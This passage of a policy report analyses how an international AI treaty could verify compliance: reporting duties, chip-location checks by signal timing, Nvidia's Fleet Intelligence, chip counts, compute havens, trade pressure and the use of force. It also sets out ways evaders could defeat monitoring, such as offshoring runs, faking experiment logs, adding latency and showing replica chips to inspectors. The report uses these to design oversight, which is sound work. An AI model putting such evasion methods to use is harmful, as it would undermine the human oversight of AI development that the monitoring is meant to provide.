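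A reporting duty would make evasion riskier, even though no firm would report a project that it knew was banned. The firm's directors would have to sign a false statement every three months, each a separate offence, and investigators could compare the reports with bank payments and cloud providers' records. Honest firms' reports would also narrow the search, since inspectors who found an undeclared cluster could rule out the projects they already knew about.

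People cannot normally be forced to incriminate themselves. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler for failing to register when registering would have exposed him to prosecution. In *California v. Byers* (1971), it upheld a law requiring every driver in an accident to stop and give their name, because the law applied to the general public and most accidents involve no crime. That is another reason to make the reporting duty cover ordinary research as well as restricted research. American companies have no right against self-incrimination, although their directors do.

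Firms would fear leaks from these reports, as cloud customers would from their providers' reports. The IAEA faces the same concern and has strict confidentiality rules. It also lets states restrict what inspectors see, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. An AI agreement would need similar protection, but the reports would still have to go to an international body as well as the firm's own government, because a government that was secretly sponsoring the research would not act on them.

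### What if the host country forbids disclosure?

Some countries have blocking laws, which forbid people to comply with certain foreign legal demands. A French law of 1968, strengthened in 1980, forbids sending commercial or technical information abroad for use as evidence in foreign proceedings, unless a treaty allows it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without government approval. A non-party state that wanted to attract AI laboratories could pass a similar law, and a subsidiary there would then have to break either that state's law or the law of its parent company's country.

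Courts do not always accept a blocking law as an excuse. In 1987 the US Supreme Court ruled that France's blocking law did not prevent American courts from ordering two French aircraft makers to produce documents. But such an order works only on a company that has something to lose in the country that issues it.

Governments can also make disclosure a condition of doing business. For years China refused to let American regulators fully inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove a company from American exchanges if inspectors were denied full access to its auditor for three years, and later shortened the period to two. In December 2022 the American regulator announced that it had gained complete access for the first time.

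An AI agreement could use the same approach by forbidding firms to place reportable research in any country whose laws prevent them from reporting it. Parties would remove their own legal obstacles when they joined. A firm would have to check the host country's law before signing a contract, and leave if the law changed. If it stayed, its home government could still demand the records of payments, instructions and results held at its head office, since these are outside the host's territory. A host state could still persuade a firm to give up the party states' markets, but few large developers could afford to.

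### Who reports a laboratory that no single firm controls?

A rule that covered only majority-owned companies would miss a laboratory in a non-party state if three firms each owned a third of it. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's good-faith standard for minority owners would help only a little, because each firm could send the laboratory a written request and say it had done its best.

Accountants have dealt with a similar problem. Before it collapsed in 2001, the American energy company Enron kept debts off its accounts by using partnerships in which outsiders needed to supply only 3% of the capital. American accounting rules now require a company to include another entity in its accounts, regardless of its shareholding, if the company has power over that entity's most important activities and could gain or lose significantly from them.

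This test would identify a firm that secretly ran a laboratory through a small stake, but it could still miss three equal owners. An AI rule should therefore also require a firm to report if it supplies money, chips, model weights or staff, or if it has a right to the results. Each of the three owners would then report separately, and inspectors could ask about any differences between their reports. The rule would also cover a customer that pays in advance and owns no shares, as Alibaba's subsidiary did with Megaspeed.

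A small investor may have no right to see what the laboratory does. The law could require investors to obtain that right before they put in any money, and give existing investors a year to negotiate it or sell their stake. Passive shareholders, such as pension funds that own a fraction of a percent of a listed company, would need an exemption, because they neither direct the research nor receive its results.

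### Can a reporting duty reach a spin-off with no formal tie?

The hardest case is when researchers resign, move to a non-party state and set up a laboratory with local money. Their former employer owns no shares in the laboratory, pays it nothing and has no contract with it. A reporting duty based on funding, control or work on the firm's behalf therefore does not apply, even if everyone expects the firm to buy the laboratory in two years.

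Three extra duties would help. The firm could be required to report when people who know restricted methods leave, so that its government knows whom to ask. Researchers who are nationals of a party could be required to report their own work abroad, as an American working for a foreign company may have to under Part 810. The firm could also be required to report if it later buys the laboratory, takes a licence for its methods or rehires its staff, and to explain where the research came from. A firm that expected to have to explain this would find it harder to profit from the arrangement.

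Reports on people who change jobs are more intrusive than reports on contracts, and they could discourage some researchers from working on safety problems that require restricted knowledge. A party could limit the duty to the few hundred people whom Scher and colleagues consider critical to frontier development. Even then, it would do little about a researcher who was a citizen of the non-party state and returned home knowing the methods, because she would not have to report anything and her former employer could report only that she had left.

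## What could attested logs and chip-location checks reveal about work done abroad?

An attested log covers only machines that have recorders, so it cannot show what ran on rented chips abroad. It can still give inspectors indirect evidence of that work, because research done abroad usually starts from something at home, and the firm can make little use of it until the results come back.

### What traces might offshored work leave at home?

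Suppose a laboratory's data centre has recorders on its outside connection and keeps logs of its AI agents, and its government can also obtain bank and staff records. Inspectors could look for these traces:

| Trace | Record that would show it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or code sent out | Large or undeclared transfers at the data centre's connection | Backups, or copies for foreign data centres that serve customers |
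| Results or trained models brought in | Incoming files, or a model in use that no logged run produced | A published model, a licence or a purchase |
| Sudden gains without logged experiments | A new training method that works the first time it appears in the log | A published paper, an idea worked out away from a computer, or luck |
| Idle staff or chips | Low chip use, or researchers who launch few jobs | Repairs, weak demand, or the agreement's own ban on their old work |
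| Payments for foreign computing | Bank records, invoices and company accounts | Lawful research, or service to customers abroad |

Outgoing files are a weak sign of research done abroad, because a foreign site can start from published weights and the client may then need to send only instructions. A stronger sign is probably a method that appears in a firm's logs without the experiments needed to develop it. Most research computing is used for work other than final training runs, so an honest log should contain many trials and failures for each success. A firm could fake the missing experiments at home, but if the method is banned, the fakes would themselves be evidence of banned research. The firm would be safer claiming that the idea came from somewhere else, or continuing to use the method abroad.

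Acting on any single trace would produce many false alarms. If 200 laboratories declared their data centres and one of them also did research abroad, a trace found in the records of 80% of offenders and 10% of honest laboratories would lead inspectors to flag about 20 honest laboratories and probably the offender. If they required two unrelated traces, each with these same rates, they would flag about two honest laboratories, but their chance of catching the offender would fall from 80% to 64%.

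### How can inspectors check where a chip is?

Inspectors can also start with the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares methods that governments could introduce within about a year.

The cheapest method is to follow a chip's serial number through invoices, shipping papers and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and many chips pass through small resellers. Inspectors still need a register of where chips should be, because without one they can't tell that any are missing.

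A second method uses timed signals, as Brass and Aarne proposed in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km, because the signal has to travel both ways. That fits a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and rules out southern China, some 2,000 km away. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in China, or in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection or an operator who adds a delay. Inspectors can therefore confirm that a chip is near an approved place, but cannot use a slow reply to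 prove that it is in a forbidden one.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a trial on rented chips that located a B200 to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks, and an older V100 to within 298 km where the nearest reliable landmark was farther away. This is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from China. It may not be precise enough for a treaty that only some neighbouring countries have joined, since Singapore is less than 50 km from both Johor in Malaysia and the Indonesian island of Batam.

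The timing method has other weaknesses:

- An operator with unusually fast lines can make a distant chip seem closer if the check assumes ordinary internet delays. Calculating with the speed of light in a vacuum prevents this, but it widens the 600 km circle to 900 km.
- Anyone who takes over a landmark can falsify its measurements.
- A chip in a crate or a warehouse cannot reply.
- Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, as Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*. They propose to recognise each chip by its physical characteristics instead, and their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests.

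Cost is not a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The upper figure is about the cost of renting a thousand H100s for six months. Two unnamed sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* say Alphabet already uses something similar to track its own AI chips.

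Physical inspection is the most direct check, but it can also fail. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm during a visit. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and, ideally, to verify a running chip's identity cryptographically.

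Inspectors could avoid travel by directing a live video tour, giving unexpected instructions to guard against AI-generated footage. They could also pick serial numbers at random and require the owner to send in those chips within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose sending the chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

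### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require some checks on advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Eastland reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism that can prevent diversion to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

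The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. It would become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed.

The act leaves the choice of technology open. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, says that inspections, sworn statements or timed signals would all be acceptable. Signals are the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, concluded in September that they were also the cheapest.

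The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, objected in March that the tracking requirements were untested and might not work. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Critics also fear that governments could use the mechanism to switch off chips remotely. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims that the act forbids kill switches, but the clause it quotes only bars reading the act as requiring one. Under the act, a chip found in the wrong country could keep running. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

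The act is mainly aimed at smuggling. A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass a location check no matter who was renting it.

### What does Fleet Intelligence report, and to whom?

Before Congress acted, Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 a requirement for neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement covers only some of these providers. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which generations of chips it would cover or what would happen to a provider that refused, as Infobae noted in *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026).

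The provider installs a small monitoring program on each server. According to Nvidia's technical introduction, the program sends data on how busy, hot and healthy the chips are to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The service can also check every day that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so the service can monitor the activity of an H100 or H200 but cannot verify its identity.

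It is less clear how the software will establish location during an audit. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) relays a Reuters report that the software estimates a chip's country or region from signal delays. But in Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, customers assign their own machines to groups by location. An audit that relied on those groups could not verify the customer's claim about where the machines are.

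The data goes first to Nvidia's service and the provider's dashboard. Nvidia says providers can use it to verify their chips' identity and location when BIS audits them, which is different from a live government feed. Before the announcement, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software. A treaty inspectorate that relied on this system would depend on a company that profits from selling the chips.

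Nvidia has published the monitoring program's code, so outsiders can test that part of the system and see what it collects, but the service that interprets the data is Nvidia's own. The 79 km result and the fingerprinting tests came from other methods, so they do not establish how accurate Fleet Intelligence is. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the number does not measure how well the software prevents diversion.

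Activity data may be more useful than location data for finding offshored research, because it would show the steady, heavy use typical of a large training run. Inspectors could then ask the provider who the customer was.

### What would it take to log a foreign site?

Inspectors would need attested logs from a foreign cluster to learn what it computed. The host state would have to consent, the operator would have to cooperate, and inspectors would have to visit to check that the recorders were genuine and covered every machine.

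| | Site in a party state | Site in a non-party state |
|---|---|---|
| Host's consent | The state gives it by joining the agreement | The state may refuse it, limit it or withdraw it |
| Operator's cooperation | The state can order it and punish a refusal | It depends on a contract or the operator's own interest |
| Trusted hardware | Inspectors can install it and return to check its seals | The operator may have it alone for long periods |
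| Inspectors | They have a right of entry | They need an invitation |
| Meaning of a refusal | A breach of the agreement | A lawful choice, though a reason for suspicion |

Some foreign operators already accept limited monitoring in return for chips. Under a BIS programme that approves foreign data centres in advance, operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. These logs list only equipment, however, and operators would find it much harder to persuade customers to accept a record of every experiment.

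The hardware is also unfinished. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure device attached to AI chips that would protect the identity key from extraction. The device could also prove that a chip was in a permitted area without revealing where, which might make hosts more willing to consent. For chips already in use, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against reverting to older firmware is probably not secure enough, and that new chips could be necessary. Recorders on the cluster's outside connection would make replacing the chips unnecessary, but somebody would still have to guard the building.

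### How many missing chips could hide a site?

Inspectors could compare the number of chips sold with the number they find. The following invented figures describe the world two years after an agreement starts, with chips counted in H100-equivalents.

| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold, according to the makers | 10,000,000 |
| Scrapped | 90,000 |
| **Should still exist** | **9,910,000** |
| Located in party states and logged | 8,900,000 |
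| Located in party states, in sets too small to need logs | 60,000 |
| Located in non-party states, without logs | 700,000 |
| In transit, storage or repair, with valid papers | 210,000 |
| **Unexplained remainder** | **40,000** |

The remainder is only 0.4% of sales, but it is enough for 40 sites of 1,000 chips each. Counting alone could rule out such a site only if fewer than 1,000 chips, or 0.01% of sales, were unexplained.

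Real records are unlikely to be that accurate. The number scrapped is based on 0.45% of chips failing each year, a replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite from an American supercomputing centre. The centre had 1,056 chips, so the rate amounts to about five failures a year. If the true rate were 0.46%, another 2,000 chips would have failed over the two years, enough to fill two hidden sites. An owner could also report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would need to see the broken ones.

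The starting stock would be uncertain too. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled to China is more than a thousand times the size of the site. Most unexplained chips would probably reflect clerical errors or be scattered among many owners. A large number of them would be a reason to investigate but would not prove that a hidden cluster existed.

Random checks work better on one owner at a time. If an owner of 5,000 chips has secretly moved 1,000, a request for 14 chips chosen at random has at least a 95% chance of including a missing one. For the same chance of finding one of 1,000 missing chips, inspectors would need to request about 300 from an owner of 100,000, or about 30,000 if they didn't know whom to suspect and drew from all 10 million.

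Chip-location checks find chips that have moved, so they would not detect an evader who rents 1,000 of the 700,000 unlogged chips in non-party states. Renting does not increase the number of chips unaccounted for, because each chip stays at its registered location and its owner could send it in for inspection the next day.

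## What can be done about states that stay outside the agreement?

Chip counts do not reveal an evader who rents chips in a non-party state, so the parties have to deal with the state that hosts them. They can make membership attractive, penalize states that stay out, or negotiate some monitoring in states that do not join. The MIRI draft also allows the parties to use force.

### Why would a state stay out?

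Data centres bring in rent, taxes and construction work, and a host country that joined the agreement would have to turn away customers who wanted to do banned research. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) uses the term "compute haven" for a country that sets itself up as an unregulated host.

Compliance also costs money. MIRI expects smaller countries to hesitate most, because monitoring costs are large relative to their economies and they have little intelligence infrastructure to build on. It also expects firms to lobby against joining if competitors in non-party states can undercut them. The draft helps a little by having Executive Council members pay the central organisation's regular budget, but every party would still have to fund its own regulator and police.

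Some governments would distrust the two leading powers. The Executive Council starts with only the United States and China, which can amend any article by mutual agreement and bind every party to the change. The terms could therefore change after a small state joined, without its consent, and it could avoid the new terms only by withdrawing and giving up its larger chip clusters. The draft's technical body also passes everything it learns to the United States and China unfiltered, so a country with promising AI firms might feel that it was giving those firms' secrets to its strongest competitors.

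A state may also stay outside the agreement because it wants to catch up while the leaders in AI have stopped. A government that doubts MIRI's forecast of catastrophe will see little reason to give up that rare chance.

### How does the price rise as other states join?

Each new member leaves fewer places for banned research, so the remaining hosts can charge more. Suppose ten states could each host one site of 1,000 H100s. At October's transaction price, each site would rent for about $24 million a year, and a state that joined could still earn that from lawful customers. Clients who want to do banned research have a total of $240 million a year to spend, and only non-parties will serve them.

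| States still outside | Rent per site | Extra income from staying out | The same, if each member's trade measures cost an outsider $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $24 million | $0 | $0 |
| 5 | $48 million | $24 million | −$26 million |
| 4 | $60 million | $36 million | −$24 million |
| 2 | $120 million | $96 million | $16 million |
| 1 | $240 million | $216 million | $126 million |

Suppose also that joining is worth $30 million a year to each state after compliance costs. Without trade measures, states join until four remain outside, because each of those four earns more by staying out. With trade measures, nine join. The last state would still gain $126 million by refusing, and to bring it in, each of the nine members would have to raise the cost it imposes on that state to about $21 million.

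The example assumes that evaders spend the same total no matter how few hosts remain. In practice, some evaders would give up, and the last host would attract the attention of every intelligence service in the coalition. The sums are also tiny compared with most countries' trade with the United States and China, which supports what Scher and colleagues expect, that nearly all states would eventually join. But a government that believed superintelligence would give it decisive power might pay a host far more than $240 million.

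In this example, denying chips to non-parties limits how much research they can host, but it also makes the chips they already have more valuable.

### What does the MIRI draft offer and threaten?

Parties would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses of AI. MIRI also wants richer parties to share costs with poorer ones and give them technical help. It suggests paying for former AI developers to move into safer research, so that a non-party would have to offer more to hire them.

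Non-parties would lose access to new chips and to the machines that make them. MIRI also proposes restricting their supply of raw materials for AI hardware and banning imports of their AI services so that their firms could not profit from skipping the rules. If that failed, the parties could use sanctions and visa bans, then sabotage or military action. The draft allows trade restrictions but does not specifically mention import bans on AI services.

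| Article | What it means for a non-party state |
|---|---|
| I | It may not own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Parties must help, or at least not impede, reasonable measures against such work there. |
| VI | Parties normally refuse to sell it AI chips or chip-making equipment. They may sell it other advanced chips only if the technical body authorises and tracks the sale. |
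| X | The draft encourages parties to help detect dangerous work there, but does not oblige them to. The Executive Council may ask the state for information. |
| XI | The dispute procedure covers only complaints between parties. |
| XII | Parties may take sanctions and, as a last resort, coercive action against it. |
| XV | A state that withdraws must first give up its covered chip clusters, and Article XII still applies to it afterwards. |

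The first row describes the parties' position, not a duty on the non-party. The treaty also does not require a non-party to admit inspectors. Article X says that "the nation in which the site is present" must admit them within 24 hours, and although these words could describe any country, they bind only the parties. A non-party's refusal could make the parties more suspicious, but it would not be a breach.

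Scher and colleagues propose letting customers from non-party states rent chips inside party states, where inspectors monitor the work. They note that parties could also withdraw this access. Keeping it open might be wiser, since a country that can rent monitored chips for its hospitals and businesses has less reason to build its own.

### Have trade measures brought outsiders in before?

The most encouraging case is the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in January 1989 and limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also banned imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. In 1990 they agreed to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United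 Nations had joined by September 2009. The trade bans and the fund were introduced at almost the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to countries' decisions to join.

The protocol's parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. An import ban on AI services would face the same difficulty, because a model trained by a banned method might look much like any other model to its users. Parties could ban all AI services from a non-party, but that would also punish firms that had done no restricted research.

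The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned its parties from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-parties since 29 April 2000, three years after it took effect. Schedule 2, one of the convention's lists of dangerous chemicals, includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and which can also be turned into mustard gas. The prospect of such restrictions helped win over American industry, which feared losing up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it took effect.

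By 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea were still outside it after about 25 years of a ban on trading certain chemicals with non-parties. Syria joined only in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes over a sarin attack, and inspectors later found that its forces had used chemical weapons again. Trade measures seem to work best on states with a large lawful industry to protect, and less well on governments that think their security depends on the forbidden weapon.

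In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed that its members would supply a state without recognised nuclear weapons only if it accepted inspection of all its nuclear material. India refused such inspections and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In September 2008 the group nevertheless exempted India at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer relations and a share of the Indian market. India promised to continue its pause in testing and to put its civilian reactors under inspection, but it kept its weapons and stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Supporters said inspectors gained access to more reactors, while critics replied that imported fuel left India free to use its own uranium for bombs.

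A large country that hosted AI research might expect similar treatment if it waited long enough. An agreement could reduce the temptation to wait by specifying in advance what a non-party must do to earn an exemption. The Montreal Protocol does this by letting parties trade normally with a non-party once they have found that it complies fully with the protocol's controls.

### Could a host accept conditions without joining?

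The United States already attaches conditions to chip exports. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. G42 had earlier agreed to phase out Chinese hardware as it sought closer ties with American firms. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice before anyone exported American AI chips or moved them through the country.

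These hosts accepted conditions because they wanted more chips. But the conditions are mainly meant to keep chips and technology away from China, and they do not forbid any line of research. A rule on exports from Malaysia also has no effect on a customer who uses the chips there. Treaty parties could ask a non-party host for more, such as customer checks and recorders on each cluster's outside connection. Article VI of the MIRI draft leaves some room for this because it sets a "presumption of denial" for sales to non-parties rather than an absolute ban. Drafters would have to reconcile this with Article I, which reserves potentially dangerous AI chips for parties.

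Taiwan's nuclear safeguards, which Scher and colleagues want to copy for AI, show how inspections can work without full membership. The inspections continued after Taiwan lost its United Nations seat in 1971, and Taiwan considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Inspections alone did not keep Taiwan from seeking a nuclear bomb. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who was secretly working for the CIA, left for the United States with evidence of a weapons programme. The US government then made Taiwan shut its largest research reactor, which it could do because Taiwan relied on American military support. A host that depended less on one of the parties to the agreement could end the inspections.

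Taiwan also differs from a compute haven because its disputed status keeps it out of many treaties it would like to join. A haven stays out by choice, so a voluntary arrangement would have to pay it more than its secret customers do.

### How much leverage does the chip supply chain give?

Few firms can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. It prints them with extreme ultraviolet machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the memory that the chips need. MIRI concludes that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined the agreement, it would be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

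That would not take away the chips a non-party already had. MIRI expects the stock to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete. But one American supercomputing centre recorded a failure rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 956 of 1,000 chips would still work after ten years, though older chips would probably fail faster. The draft also restricts research into better chips, so a non-party's chips would become obsolete more slowly than chips do now.

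Denial is also less effective if the supplier prefers the revenue or the customer does not want the product. Esposito and Sergi (2026), in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*, describe how the Trump administration opened the way for sales of H200 chips to China in return for a 25% levy. Beijing then indicated that it would allow purchases only in exceptional circumstances.

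Chip-making machines give the supplier more lasting influence because they need constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace parts. Some experts think advanced machines would stop working within a year without this service. But most of the engineers are Chinese and could take jobs with the factories, and local firms could supply some of the parts.

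### What does the MATCH Act do about reluctant allies?

Control of the supply chain also requires the countries in it to agree. American companies may not service advanced machines in many Chinese factories, while Dutch and Japanese companies still can. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would press those allies to adopt the American restrictions. The version before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), sets out the process:

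1. American officials start negotiating with allies as soon as the act becomes law. Within 90 days they also identify the most important machines and the Chinese factories to restrict.
2. After 240 days they either certify that every allied supplier has equivalent controls or name those that do not. The Commerce Secretary may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.
3. The Commerce Department applies American controls to machines from the countries on the list. It can claim authority over a foreign machine that contains any controlled American part, however small.
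4. If an ally later adopts equivalent rules, the department may lift its controls. If the ally then weakens those rules, the department must restore the controls within 60 days.

The Senate bill allows 150 days for negotiation, with a possible extension of 90, according to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. Eastland reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had cleared the act for the annual defence bill. They kept the negotiation period but softened the rules on servicing from an outright ban to a requirement that companies get American permission.

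The Netherlands has lobbied hard against the act. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). Germany has objected too, and European politicians complain that Washington wants to stop European sales of chipmaking machines to China while letting American firms sell some AI chips there. The Dutch manufacturer ASML expects about 20% of this year's sales to come from China.

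Opponents of the act also think that fixed deadlines weaken American negotiators. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion piece, cites an earlier case in which flexible pressure worked. The United States had imposed its own licence requirements on two ASML machines, and in September 2024 the Dutch government updated its rules and took over the licensing. The case also helps supporters of the act, because the Dutch moved after the United States had acted alone.

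An AI agreement could use the same sequence with a state that supplied chips or equipment to non-parties. That sequence would be too slow for a state that already hosted a thousand H100s, because those chips could complete eight training runs at the draft's ban threshold in 240 days.

### Would denial build up a rival chip industry?

Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, argues that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Supporters reply that China is still far behind. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that without foreign tools China could not make its own chips and probably would not be able to for years, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). ChinaTalk finds some truth on both sides, because Chinese firms are at or near the frontier in machines that deposit and etch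 materials, but not in the machines that print circuits.

The objection is much weaker against a treaty that includes China, because an outsider would then have to build an industry that China has not completed despite years of state support. If China stayed out, a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a large group of customers with nowhere else to buy.

### When could the parties use force?

Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" when it has credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary and proportionate. The party must first try sanctions or other peaceful measures, except in emergencies. It must also explain its purpose publicly, stop when the threat ends and not occupy territory permanently.

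The safeguards have weaknesses. The Executive Council reviews an action only after it starts. Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. The draft also assumes that any unauthorised AI development above its training limits aims at superintelligence. A non-party that trained a chatbot like DeepSeek-V3, whose training exceeded those limits, could therefore become a target even if it wanted the model for ordinary business.

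A treaty cannot take away a non-party's rights under the United Nations Charter. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence, but the Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and lawyers who would allow a state to act earlier usually require an attack to be imminent. In June 1981 Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce material for bombs. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Iraq later built a larger and better-hidden programme, although historians disagree about how far the bombing caused this.

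Using force can also deprive the parties of information. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Attacking a nuclear-armed host would also risk the kind of catastrophe that the agreement exists to prevent. MIRI accepts some risk of conflict because it considers the danger of superintelligence comparable to that of nuclear war. A government that considers the danger much smaller would see a strike on a foreign data centre as aggression.

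Sanctions are safer but slower. North Korea has continued its nuclear programme under United Nations sanctions since 2006. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that detecting a forbidden run after somebody has trained and copied the model is informative but too late to serve as a warning. It proposes that countries agree beforehand on graduated responses, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access. A non-party would not have agreed to the inspections, but the parties could still announce which markets it would lose and how quickly.

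### Would poorer states see a cartel?

The United States and China already lead in frontier AI, and under the MIRI draft they would also decide which training methods are acceptable and could limit world production of AI chips. A poorer country could reasonably suspect that the two were protecting their lead. Developing countries have made similar complaints about the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members decide among themselves what others may buy.

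Scher and colleagues defend the small Executive Council on the grounds that it could decide quickly, and say that other countries could join it. They also argue that the restrictions would bind the two leading countries, which would give up their own frontier research. That is a substantial concession, but those two countries would still have the best existing models and most of the chips.

The Montreal Protocol's fund is a better model for sharing power. Developing and developed countries have seven seats each on its executive committee, and the fund has approved billions of dollars for projects since 1991. An AI agreement could give poorer members half the seats on a body that allocates computing time. It could also guarantee them a minimum amount that neither the United States nor China could withdraw in an unrelated dispute. Without that guarantee, a government might prefer to keep a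 few thousand chips of its own outside the agreement.
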